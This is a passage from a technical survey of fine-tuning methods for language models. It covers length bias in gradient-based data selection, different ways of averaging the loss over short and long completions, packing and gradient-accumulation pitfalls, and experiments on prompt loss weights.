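A method that ranks examples by raw gradients tends to put short ones first, whatever the ranking is for. Xia and colleagues computed their score both as the dot product of two gradients and as their cosine similarity. The dot product depends on the gradients' norms and directions, while the cosine similarity depends only on their directions. For each version, they trained Llama-2 7B on the highest-ranked 5% of the data and tested it on MMLU, TydiQA (finding the answer to a question in a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the test scores, with the mean length in tokens of the selected examples in brackets.

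| Test | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product gave very short examples for all three tests and slightly worse results than random selection on two of them. Selecting by cosine similarity gave better results on all three. The examples it selected were 15 tokens long for MMLU, where the answer is a letter, and about average length for BBH, where the model writes out its reasoning. A preference for short examples is a bias when it comes from the size of the gradient, but it may be useful when the target task has short answers.

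The mistake has more serious consequences in safety work. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues score the risk of each training example to find the ones responsible. They compute the parameter update that the example would cause, measure how far it points along a "danger" direction obtained by training on harmful data, and subtract how far it points along a safety direction. To test the scores, they ranked Dolly examples from highest to lowest, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 from across the ranking, and counted how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

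Without normalisation, the examples in the riskiest group had completions averaging 12 tokens, and compliance did not fall steadily from one group to the next. When Wang and colleagues instead grouped the examples by length alone, the model trained on the shortest completions, which averaged 3 tokens, was the safest of the five and complied with 1.82% of the harmful requests. The raw score had largely been measuring how short the completions were. They then divided the update to each weight matrix by its norm, so that only its direction affected the score. With one version of this corrected score, compliance on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell steadily from 73.7% for the riskiest group to 0.6% for the safest. The decline was not steady for every model and dataset they tried.

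Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the high loss of short completions, which they say produces large gradients. This is probably only part of the cause. The derivative of a token's loss with respect to its own score never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a token with a loss of 12 nats has hardly any more gradient on that score than one with a loss of 4.6. Short completions differ from long ones in that a large fraction of their tokens are hard to predict, and few are easy enough to lower the average.

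Normalisation has not solved the problem. *TRIM* (2025) reports that LESS and another selection method, TAGCOS, still favoured short examples when choosing mathematics data, with mean lengths of 323 and 259 tokens. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audited a set of 155,000 human preference pairs. People had preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of all pairs, but in 80.6% of the tenth ranked highest by TracIn, the dot-product method on which LESS builds. Two other gradient-based methods gave 57.2% and 45.3%. Training on the TracIn selection would expose a model to a preference for brevity that the people who labelled the data did not have. The audit covers a single run and does not establish that this shift caused the poorer generalisation the paper also observed.

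Selecting by low mean loss has the opposite tendency. Some methods keep the answers that the model already predicts well before training, on the theory that they suit it best. Wang and colleagues tested four such methods in their step-length study, using 800 mathematics problems with 20 responses each. All four tended to select responses with long steps, in which the improbable first tokens count for less. When the researchers left the first token of every step out of the score, the model trained on the selected data averaged 44.6 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.5 for the best earlier method. A regression that removed the influence of the first tokens' share raised the average to 47.5. Training still included the first tokens, and some schemes give such decisive tokens more weight in the loss.

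In this experiment, longer responses had lower mean losses, as expected, but the selected responses were shorter in total than the rest, at about 9,800 tokens against 15,400. One of the four models that wrote the responses used much longer steps, and its responses had lower losses than the other three models' responses at every length. Differences in style can therefore hide or reverse the usual effect of length in data pooled from several sources.

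### Training curves and comparisons between datasets

A falling loss curve is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the completions. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B separately on the 1,000 longest, the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 random examples of two instruction datasets. They divided each loss by its starting value to compare the curves. The curve for the longest examples fell most slowly, and they concluded that long answers are harder to fit and provide more supervision.

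The curves alone cannot establish this. In the worked example, learning the letter lowers the loss on the short answer to 7% of its starting value and the loss on the long answer to only 98.6%, although the model has learned the same thing in both cases. Dividing each curve by its starting value puts them on one scale, but they still measure different things. The trained models' scores are better evidence for long examples. On the Alpaca data, the model trained on the longest examples scored 3.96 on MT-Bench, against 1.78 for the one trained on the shortest. MT-Bench questions call for developed answers, so these scores are little evidence about tasks where one word is enough.

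Even on a fixed set of examples, a lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers. Xia and colleagues tracked validation loss and accuracy while training three models and found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the most accurate. A low loss before training does not identify good data either. Panigrahi and colleagues found that a small model's initial loss on each large model's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with the small model's accuracy after training on those answers. They also point out that repetitive text becomes almost perfectly predictable. A long, repetitive answer can therefore have a very low loss and a very small gradient but be useless for training.

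For short completions, it helps to record the losses on the first token, the end token and the remaining tokens separately. If a steep early fall in loss comes only from the end token, the model has learned when to stop. Unlike a 200-token explanation, the answer token of a multiple-choice question has a natural reference point, since guessing evenly among four options gives a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats.

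Mean loss can also differ between datasets because they contain different proportions of short and long completions. If a validation set is half one-letter answers and half 200-token answers like those above, the mean loss over examples is 0.63. If only a tenth of the examples are one-letter answers, the same model's mean loss is 0.53. Losses from two models are comparable when they are measured on the same held-out examples with the same tokenizer, preferably with short and long completions reported separately.

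## Averaging short and long completions in one batch

A training program has to combine the losses of all the completions in a batch into one number. Weighting every token equally makes a long completion count for more than a short one, while weighting every example equally makes each token in a long completion count for less than a token in a short one. Some developers choose one of these averages or a compromise between them, but others get one by accident from the way their code divides the batch.

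### One family of averages

Let example $i$ have $n_i$ counted tokens, meaning tokens with nonzero weight in the loss, and let $\bar\ell_i$ be its mean loss over them. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model that reads text and images, writes the common averages as one family with an exponent $\alpha$:

$$L = \sum_i q_i\,\bar\ell_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the token average, because the factor $n_i$ cancels the division by $n_i$ inside the mean. With $\alpha = 0$ it is the example average, and with $\alpha = 1/2$ the square-root average. Each token of example $i$ has weight $q_i/n_i$, which is proportional to $n_i^{\alpha-1}$. The next table shows the three averages for a batch with one 10-token completion and one 1,000-token completion.

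| Average | $\alpha$ | Weight of the short completion | Weight of the long completion | Weight of one short-completion token relative to one long-completion token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 1% | 99% | 1 |
| Square-root | 1/2 | 9% | 91% | 10 |
| Example | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100 |

Short completions usually have a higher mean loss per token, so the reported loss also depends on the choice of average. If the means are 1.8 nats for the short completion and 1.0 for the long one, the batch loss is 1.01 under the token average, 1.07 under the square-root average and 1.40 under the example average.

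Most datasets do not have equal numbers of short and long completions. If nine examples in ten have 10 tokens and the tenth has 1,000, the short ones get 8% of the weight under the token average, 47% under the square-root average and 90% under the example average. *EviRover* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, describes this concentration with the effective sample size, usually defined as $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is example $i$'s share of the weight. A batch of nine short completions and one long one has an effective size of 1.2 examples under the token average, 3.3 under the square-root average and 10 under the example average.

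Short completions have more influence than their weights alone would give them, because their mean losses have larger gradients. If the logarithmic rule that Panigrahi and colleagues found holds from 10 to 1,000 tokens, the short completion in the two-example batch contributes about 3% of the summed gradient norms under the token average, 23% under the square-root average and 75% under the example average.

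The choice also affects when the model learns to stop. Suppose two examples have the same prompt and the same first nine completion tokens. One completion then ends, and the other continues to 1,000 tokens. Because the context is identical up to that point, the model must give a single probability of ending there. The loss is lowest when that probability equals the shorter example's share of the two tokens' combined weight, which is 50% under the token average, 91% under the square-root average and 99% under the example average. Only the token average reproduces the frequency in the data, and the other two teach the model to stop early. The effect is weaker when the prompt makes clear how long the answer should be.

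### What developers chose

Work on very long answers gives one reason to use the token average. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024) found that the chat models of the time rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when a user asked for 10,000. The paper traced the limit to fine-tuning data with almost no answers above that length, and added to 180,000 ordinary chat examples another 6,000 with outputs of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models trained with the loss averaged by example did worse on tasks with long outputs, so the paper uses the token average, but it gives no figures for this comparison.

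The choice of average could matter so much here because it changes how much weight the long examples get. They were 3% of the dataset, so the example average gave them 3% of the weight. If the long answers averaged 6,000 words and the ordinary ones 400 (an assumed figure), the token average would give the long ones 33% and the square-root average 11%.

*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for using the token average in a similar project, but does not compare it with another averaging method. Its success with 666 carefully filtered long examples is therefore evidence about the data, not the averaging.

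*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning in two stages that use different averages. The first stage averages the loss over all output tokens in the batch. The second averages it within each conversation and then across conversations, to reduce "the dominance of long outputs". The second stage also added examples of up to 512,000 tokens and halved the batch size, so comparing the models from the two stages would not isolate the effect of the average.

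Several developers of models for text and images prefer the square-root average because their data include both long explanations and answers of a word or a few coordinates. Bie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.0-Uni*, report sample lengths that differ by up to two orders of magnitude. They write that long sequences dominate the gradient under the token average, while the example average "encourages brevity", which agrees with the stopping calculation above. Their model is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, so $n_i$ is the number of hidden tokens. They multiply each example's summed loss by $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, so its total weight is proportional to $\sqrt{n_i}$.

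Bie and colleagues divide by the sum of the factors $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, whereas the family above divides by the sum of the total weights $\sqrt{n_i}$. The relative weights within a batch are the same, but the batch loss grows with length. In the two-example batch, a loss of 1 nat on every token would give a batch loss of 100, ignoring the extra factors of the diffusion objective.

*InternVL3.5* (2025) uses "square averaging" in pretraining to avoid a bias towards longer or shorter responses. For conversations, it counts only the response tokens. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots and vehicles, adopts square averaging for the same reason and presents it as an alternative to both token and sample averaging. These descriptions fit $\alpha = 1/2$.

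### The Youtu-VL comparison

*Youtu-VL 2.0* compares the square-root average with the token average. The developers used the token average for most of pretraining and switched to the square-root average for the last stage, in which a sequence can have 256,000 tokens. At that length, a few very long samples would supply most of the loss under the token average. The developers trained one version with each average on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the square-root version's score minus the token-average version's, in points.

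| Tests | Difference |
|---|---|
| Text, overall | 0.00 |
| Knowledge | +0.20 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | −0.07 |
| Code | −0.29 |
| Vision and language, overall | +0.73 |
| Grounding | +3.93 |
| Other vision-language categories | each within 0.25 of zero |
| Long context, overall | +0.46 |
| RULER (mostly finding planted facts) | +0.05 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | +0.93 |
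| MRCR v2 (recalling parts of long conversations) | +0.41 |

Nearly all of the vision-language gain comes from grounding, in which the model locates an object or a button in an image. Scores rose by 9.20 points on RefSpatial, 4.78 on RefCOCO and 4.61 on OSWorld-G. This is plausible because grounding answers are usually a few coordinates, and the square-root average gives short targets more weight. However, scores on other visual questions with short answers barely changed. The developers say that the experiment does not show which sample lengths produced the gains or that training was more stable.

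The other differences are mostly a fraction of a point and could be noise. The experiment also covers pretraining on documents and image data without a chat template, and it does not test the example average. It supports the square-root average for data that mixes short, precise visual answers with very long documents, but it is weaker evidence for ordinary instruction data.

### How code changes the average by accident

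A batch is often too large for the memory of one processor. The program then divides it into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each in turn, and adds up the results before changing the parameters. This is gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once. Let micro-batch $k$ of $K$ have a summed loss $S_k$ over $N_k$ counted tokens. The token average of the batch and the quantity that many programs computed instead are

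$$\frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k N_k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{N_k}$$

The two are equal when every $N_k$ is the same. Otherwise the mean of means gives every micro-batch equal weight, however few tokens it contains. With one example per micro-batch, the token average becomes the example average, and the 10-token completion's weight rises from 1% to 50%. Developers choose the micro-batch size to fit in memory and may not expect it to affect what the model learns.

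The weight of each completion also depends on how the examples are grouped. Suppose two 10-token and two 1,000-token completions are split into micro-batches of two. The short completions together get 1% of the weight if each is paired with a long one, but 50% if they are paired with each other. Programs often group examples of similar length to reduce padding, the filler that makes sequences equally long, and this grouping makes the error larger.

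Hugging Face's Transformers library had this fault, which users widely reported in autumn 2024. The Tülu 3 developers encountered it in their own training, and *Tulu 3* warns that changing the gradient accumulation can greatly affect a model's performance.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains why the fault went unnoticed. Fine-tuning code is derived from pretraining code, which fills every sequence with text and counts every token, so all micro-batches have equal token counts. In instruction tuning, completion lengths vary and the prompt is masked, so the counts differ at almost every step. In the paper's experiments, correcting the average measurably improved results, though less than correcting an unrelated fault in the optimiser did.

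Training on several processors causes the same error when each one computes its own mean loss before the program averages across them. Suppose one of eight processors has 100 counted tokens and the others have 4,000 each. The 100 tokens should get 0.4% of the weight but get 12.5%, so each counts 40 times as much as a token on the other processors.

These errors can distort experiments on the prompt loss weight (PLW). If every sequence is full, full-sequence loss gives equal token counts and the mean of means is correct, but completion-only loss on the same sequences gives unequal counts. An experimenter who changes the PLW from 1 to 0 may therefore also change the relative weight of short and long completions without noticing.

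Some programs compute a mean of means deliberately. *SPECTRUM* (2026) processes one example at a time and describes the resulting example average as an explicit choice. It also counts prompt tokens, so each example's fixed weight is divided between its prompt and its completion, and a longer prompt leaves less weight for the completion.

### Packing

Packing joins several examples into one long sequence, so that processors spend less time on padding or waiting for other processors to finish. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on the Tülu 3 data, with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, took 16.7 GPU-days with random batches and 4.4 with packed ones.

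Packing changes the average if the loss code treats a pack as one example. A program that processes one example at a time and averages the results gives the 10-token and the 1,000-token completion 50% of the weight each. If the two are packed into one sequence, the program averages over all 1,010 tokens, and the short completion gets about 1%. An example's weight therefore depends on which other examples share its sequence. The same 10-token completion gets 10% of its pack's weight if it is packed with nine other 10-token completions.

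*LongAlign* (2024), an earlier paper by Bai and several of the same colleagues, restores the example average. It gives each target token a weight of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of target tokens in its example, then multiplies by $K/M$, where $K$ is the number of packs in the batch and $M$ the number of examples. Averaging over packs divides by $K$ and cancels that factor, so the result is the sum of the examples' mean losses divided by $M$, the same as without packing. A mask also stops tokens from attending to other examples in the pack. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) had already separated the losses in a pack and normalised each by its own length, for an older kind of model that fills in masked words.

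*LongAlign* and *LongWriter* use opposite averages, although they appeared within a year of each other and share several authors. They differ because *LongAlign* aimed to keep packing from changing the weights of the examples, while *LongWriter* aimed to make the model learn from a small number of very long answers.

### Summing the loss or counting tokens globally

Summing token losses avoids the gradient-accumulation fault, because the total is the same however the program groups the tokens. Tülu 3 uses this fix. In tests that fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on the older Tülu 2 data with several learning rates and loss types, a summed loss with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ worked best.

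The sum also gives tokens in different batches the same coefficient of 1, although Adam's rescaling partly changes the sizes of the resulting steps. The token average divides by each batch's token count, so a token in a batch of 2,000 has five times the coefficient of a token in a batch of 10,000.

Yao and colleagues object that summing the loss makes the gradient too large when sequences are long, and they show gradient norms on the order of $10^5$. With Adam, large gradients alone need not be harmful, but clipping and variation between batches can still affect the result.

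Their alternative divides the summed loss on each processor by $B\,T_{\text{ave}}$, where $B$ is the number of samples on that processor and $T_{\text{ave}}$ is the average number of counted tokens per sample across all processors. If every processor has the same $B$, averaging over the processors gives exactly the token average of the whole batch. *SFT-then-RL* also recommends summing the losses and token counts over the whole batch before dividing. The same approach works for other exponents. *Youtu-VL 2.0* divides its square-root weights by their sum over all micro-batches and processors.

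Yao and colleagues compared four normalisers by fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on the Tülu 3 data and about 2,000 examples from LongCite, a dataset with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Normaliser | General tasks | LongBench | RULER at 128K | LongCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 42.5 | 65.2 | 70.5 |
| Example average | 55.5 | 42.9 | 46.1 | 70.3 |
| Token average, computed locally | 56.6 | 41.6 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
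| Token average, counted globally | 58.2 | 43.1 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

The large difference is on RULER at 128,000 tokens, where the example average scored about 20 points below the others. In a separate comparison in the same paper, training with LongAlign's weights scored 57.5 on this test, against 67.4 for a packing method with the token average, although the two runs also packed the data differently. At 32,000 tokens they scored nearly the same, at 84.5 and 85.0. These figures support *LongWriter*'s choice, but for a different ability, since RULER tests reading long inputs and not writing long answers. Yao and colleagues do not explain why the example average lowers the RULER score.

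The smaller differences are less certain. The global count scored 1.6 points higher than the local one on general tasks. The comparison kept every other training setting fixed, so the plain sum did not get its own learning rate, which the Tülu 3 developers had found it needed. The table is therefore stronger evidence against the example average on this mixture than against a well-tuned sum.

### The same choice in reinforcement learning

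GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, has the model write a group of answers to each question, then makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. The original version averages the loss within each answer and then across answers. *DAPO* (2025) replaced this example average with a token average, arguing that the example average teaches the model too little from good long reasoning and penalises repetition and gibberish in long answers too weakly. The change raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition only from 41% to 42%, but the developers report that it also made training more stable and kept answers from becoming excessively long. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also uses the token average, so that long answers to hard problems do not receive weaker gradients per token.

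In supervised fine-tuning, every completion is a target, so length affects only how strongly the model learns each one. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning, where weights can be negative, length can also change the balance between encouraging some answers and discouraging others. Suppose two correct answers of 100 tokens each have a weight of +1, and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each have a weight of −1. Under the token average, the wrong answers carry ten times the total weight of the correct ones. The example average makes the totals equal, but each token in a wrong answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a correct one, and the longer a wrong answer is, the smaller its penalty per token. *EviRover* prefers the example average for agents, because a few very long runs would otherwise dominate the update and upset the balance between positive and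 negative weights.

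## Fractional prompt weights tested on short and long completions

Huerta-Enochian and Ko ran the first controlled test of OpenAI's advice to put a small weight on the prompt when completions are short. They expected two opposing effects. Loss on the prompt might preserve the pretrained model's general ability to predict text, which loss on a few completion tokens might not do. It would also devote part of training to writing prompts, which the model doesn't do in use. They therefore expected scores to rise as the prompt loss weight (PLW) increased from 0, then fall past some best value. They expected both the best value and the size of the effect to shrink as completions got longer relative to prompts.

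### Sixty training runs

Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained Alpaca again with every combination of ten PLWs, three datasets and two pretrained models, LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, each with 7 billion parameters. They otherwise kept Alpaca's code and settings across the 60 runs. The last column below is the mean completion length times the number of examples, about 52,000 in each dataset.

| Dataset | Mean prompt tokens | Mean completion tokens | Generation ratio | Completion tokens in total |
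|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaDataShort | 179.3 | 14.6 | 0.082 | 0.8 million |
| AlpacaData | 19.7 | 64.5 | 3.27 | 3.4 million |
| AlpacaDataCleaned | 20.6 | 162.7 | 7.83 | 8.4 million |

Under completion-only loss, a model trained on AlpacaDataShort learns from about one eleventh as many target tokens as one trained on AlpacaDataCleaned. Prompt loss could therefore help on the short data just because it gives the model more text to learn from.

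Each of the 60 models was tested on 13 benchmarks. Four are multiple-choice tests: ARC Challenge (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), WinoGrande (working out which person or thing a sentence refers to) and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For these, the test software compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the model generates no text. Seven need short written answers: the written form of TruthfulQA and six translation tests between English and French, German or Romanian. The other two, AlpacaEval 1.0 and PandaLM, use a judge model to compare long answers.

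### From 780 scores to one curve

Seven of the ten PLWs lie between 0 and 0.1, because the researchers expected the interesting changes to happen there. On an ordinary axis these seven would be squeezed into the first tenth. Huerta-Enochian and Ko spread them out by raising each PLW to the power 0.30103:

$$w_p = \text{PLW}^{\,0.30103}$$

They chose this exponent, semi-arbitrarily by their own account, to put a PLW of 0.1 in the middle of the scale. Dividing the PLW by ten halves the transformed value.

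| PLW | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1 |

A plain average of the 13 benchmark scores mostly reflects AlpacaEval and PandaLM, where models differ most. For each dataset and benchmark, the researchers therefore set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and scaled the others in proportion. If ARC Challenge scores ran from 52 to 54 and AlpacaEval win rates from 30 to 50 (made-up figures), a one-point gain on ARC and a ten-point gain on AlpacaEval would both count as 0.5.

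This scaling lets every benchmark contribute to the result, but it also amplifies noise. If a benchmark's scores vary only by chance, their range still becomes 0 to 1. The six translation tests were noisy, and they supply almost half of the scores.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko then fitted a mixed regression to the scaled scores of each dataset. It estimates one parabola for the typical benchmark, but each benchmark's curve can differ from it, and LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 can have different overall levels. The researchers tested whether the typical parabola was distinguishable from a flat line.

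### A curve on the short data only

For AlpacaDataShort it was, with a p-value below 0.001. The fitted curve is

$$-4.284\,(w_p - 0.652)^2 + 0.781$$

The curve peaks at a transformed PLW of 0.652, or a PLW of 0.242. It is negative at a PLW of 0, but the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the curve's values must be log-odds, the software's default scale for this kind of regression. Converting them back gives the following scaled scores.

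| PLW | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.242 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scaled score | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The largest improvement comes from giving the prompt any appreciable weight. A PLW of 0.01 supplies more than half of the total gain, and full-sequence loss (PLW = 1) is still much better than completion-only loss. The curve is almost level between 0.1 and 0.5, so the data cannot support three decimals of precision for the peak at 0.242. A different exponent in the transform would probably have moved the peak.

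The p-values for the other two datasets were 0.237 (AlpacaData) and 0.086 (AlpacaDataCleaned). The software also warned that it could not fit the model properly for either, and simpler models showed no significant relationship. Huerta-Enochian and Ko conclude that developers can safely ignore the PLW on data with medium or long completions. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for an effect on data with short completions, because a failed fit cannot establish that the effect is zero. The estimated parabolas for both datasets also rise and then fall, with about a fifth of the curvature of the parabola for short completions. The results support a weaker conclusion, that any effect on these two datasets is too small to distinguish from the noise across 20 models.

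Each combination of PLW, model and dataset was run only once, and all the runs use the same random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples. The researchers say that results varied little in early trials because they trained no new layers from scratch. Sharing a seed makes the runs more comparable, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with another order. The regression probably also overstates how certain its results are. It accounts for the benchmark and the pretrained model but otherwise treats the 13 scores of one model as independent, even though a lucky run can raise several of them at once. The neighbouring PLWs are somewhat reassuring because they act as rough repeats of one another, and a smooth rise across ten separately trained models is unlikely to result from chance in one run.

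### Different best weights for different tasks

The single optimum hides a disagreement between the benchmarks. On AlpacaDataShort, the individual curves fall into these groups.

| Benchmarks | As the PLW rises, scores | Best PLW | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, PIQA, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA (written) | rise, then fall | 0.01 to 0.1 | under 2 points |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | rise, then level off | near 1 | under 2 points |
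| AlpacaEval 1.0, PandaLM | rise, then level off | near 1 | about 20 points |
| Six translation tests | show no clear pattern | – | under 2 points |

The fitted optimum of 0.242 is too high for the benchmarks in the top row and too low for the long-answer ones. This compromise depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the researchers included. More long-answer tests would have raised it, and dropping PandaLM would probably have lowered it. A developer who knows the model's intended use would do better to consult the row that matches it.

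However, the rows do not divide neatly by answer length. The written form of TruthfulQA behaves like the multiple-choice tests, while its multiple-choice form behaves like the long-answer tests. Huerta-Enochian and Ko call this surprising but do not explain it. This is a reason to be cautious about the rule that short answers need a low PLW and long answers a high one.

On all seven benchmarks with a clear pattern, almost every positive PLW did better than masking the prompt completely. On the four in the top row, the best models trained on AlpacaDataShort matched or beat the best trained on AlpacaDataCleaned. These differences are small in absolute terms. ARC Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but when scores span less than two points,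 it is still hard to tell from single runs whether the best PLW is 0.01 or 0.1.

The gain on long answers is far too large to be noise of this kind, since 20 points on AlpacaEval is about 160 of its 805 instructions. The cause of the gain is in doubt, however, because of how the researchers made the short dataset.

### Prompt inversion

Huerta-Enochian and Ko used prompt inversion to make a short-completion dataset that otherwise resembled AlpacaDataCleaned. Prompt inversion gives the model the answer and has it predict the question. In one example, the question is who the President of South Korea is, and the original 34-word answer says that the president changes every five years and that an internet search would give the name.

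| | Original | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Who is the President of South Korea?" | "Predict the prompt that generated the following AI output." |
| Input text | none | the 34-word answer |
| Completion | the 34-word answer | "Who is the President of South Korea?" |
| Generation ratio, in words | 34/7 = 4.86 | 7/43 = 0.16 |

If the original example had an input text, the new instruction includes it as context. The researchers inverted only examples whose completion was longer than the prompt, so AlpacaDataShort also contains some examples in their original form. Inversion gives both datasets nearly the same text, which rules out differences in topic or quality as an explanation. The researchers regard the inverted examples as language-understanding tasks, because the model must understand an answer to guess its question.

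The difficulty is that the prompt in an inverted example is mostly a good assistant's answer, so loss on it trains the model to write good answers, whereas prompt loss on ordinary instruction data trains the model to write user requests. The input texts in AlpacaDataShort average 162.3 tokens, almost exactly the average length of the completions in AlpacaDataCleaned.

The rules of probability make the point more exact. Let $q$ be the original question and $a$ the original answer, and leave the template aside. The probability of the pair can be split in either order:

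$$\ln p(a) + \ln p(q\mid a) = \ln p(q,a) = \ln p(q) + \ln p(a\mid q)$$

With the signs reversed, the left side is the full-sequence loss on the inverted example and the right side is the full-sequence loss on the original. Completion-only loss keeps just one term, $\ln p(q\mid a)$ for the inverted example and $\ln p(a\mid q)$ for the original. Raising the PLW from 0 to 1 on AlpacaDataShort therefore moves the model from learning only to guess questions from answers to learning the whole question-and-answer pair in reverse order. Training in reverse order is not interchangeable with training in the original order, because a network that has learned text in one order does not automatically predict it well in the other, but the two share most of their subject matter and style.

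This alone could produce much of the 20-point gain. With the prompt masked, the model trains on completions of about 15 tokens, most of them questions or instructions, so it gets almost no practice in writing the developed answers that AlpacaEval requires. With the prompt unmasked, it trains on millions of tokens of such answers. If the improvement comes from learning to answer, unmasking the prompts of a natural short-completion dataset, such as reviews to classify, would bring no similar benefit.

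Alpaca's template weakens this explanation because it puts the input and the response under separate headings. The old answers appear under the input heading, while the text under the response heading stays short at every PLW. For the practice to help on AlpacaEval, the model has to apply what it learned about writing from the input text to its responses. Language models often generalise in this way, but the experiment does not measure how far these did.

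The confound also doesn't explain the multiple-choice results well. Scores on ARC Challenge, PIQA and WinoGrande improve at PLWs of 0.01 to 0.1 and then decline, even though the amount of training on good answers keeps growing with the PLW. The old answers might contribute to the early rise, since they contain facts about the world, but something else must cause the decline.

Comparing the datasets at an equal prompt share gives another reason to suspect that the content of the prompts matters. The prompt has 11% of the loss weight both at a PLW of 0.01 on AlpacaDataShort and at a PLW of 1 on AlpacaDataCleaned. Raising the prompt's share from zero to 11% increases the fitted scaled score from 0.26 to 0.52 on AlpacaDataShort, but produced no significant change on AlpacaDataCleaned. The scaled scores of two datasets are not strictly comparable, but the results should have been more alike if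 only the prompt's share mattered. The difference could arise because the AlpacaDataShort prompts contain old answers, or because the dataset has so few completion tokens that a little extra text may help a great deal. The main experiment cannot separate these explanations because both apply to AlpacaDataShort and neither applies to the other datasets.

### UltraFeedback and Dolly

A follow-up experiment comes closer to separating them. Huerta-Enochian and Ko repeated the training on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, a collection of requests with answers written by language models, and on Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote. The generation ratio is 1.77 for UltraFeedback and 0.83 for Dolly. The researchers also trained on inverted versions of both datasets and added LLaMA 3 8B to the pretrained models.

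The inverted versions gave the same rise and fall as AlpacaDataShort, so the curve is probably not specific to the Alpaca data. The confound remains, because the inverted versions also use good answers as prompts.

The unmodified versions matter more for that question. Their prompts contain instructions and reference texts, with no answers moved into them, so the prompt loss trained the models only on that material. Scores still tended to rise with the PLW, though less clearly, so training on prompts seems to help somewhat even without inversion. The evidence is modest, because the researchers judged the trend by eye from a combined plot of the two datasets and report no significance test for it. Dolly's ratio is also ten times that of AlpacaDataShort, so the follow-up does not test very short completions in their natural form.

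The rising trend on UltraFeedback, a long-completion dataset, is also somewhat at odds with the advice to ignore the PLW on such data. The researchers take the weak trend to mean that the effect fades gradually as the ratio increases, which fits the results better than a sharp cutoff at a ratio of 1.

Prompt share may explain why scores on these datasets rose without falling again. Even at a PLW of 1, the prompt has 36% of the weight on UltraFeedback and 55% on Dolly, compared with 92% on AlpacaDataShort, so these prompts never reached the very large shares at which the curve for the short data turned down. Matching the prompt share at the fitted optimum on AlpacaDataShort would take a PLW of about 5 on UltraFeedback and 2.5 on Dolly, far outside the usual range. This explanation is tentative, since the comparison between AlpacaDataShort and AlpacaDataCleaned suggests that prompt share is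 not the only factor.

### Predicted optima by length ratio

An appendix uses the results to build a rough guide for choosing a PLW. Huerta-Enochian and Ko made two more datasets by inverting selected examples of AlpacaDataCleaned. AlpacaDataMedium has a generation ratio of 1.0, and AlpacaDataTiny has a ratio of 0.042. They then fitted a smooth surface that predicts the benchmark score from the PLW and the generation ratio, and used it to estimate the best PLW at each ratio. In the table, "flat" means that the predicted scores at that ratio differ by less than 5% of the score range, so the choice of PLW hardly matters. The written-answer column covers TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval and PandaLM.

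| Generation ratio | All benchmarks | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.292 |
| 1.0 | 0.155 | 0.183 | 0.321 |
| 1.5 | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.385 |
| 2.0 | 0.239 | flat | 0.679 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | flat | flat | flat |
| 8.0 | flat | flat | 0.654 |

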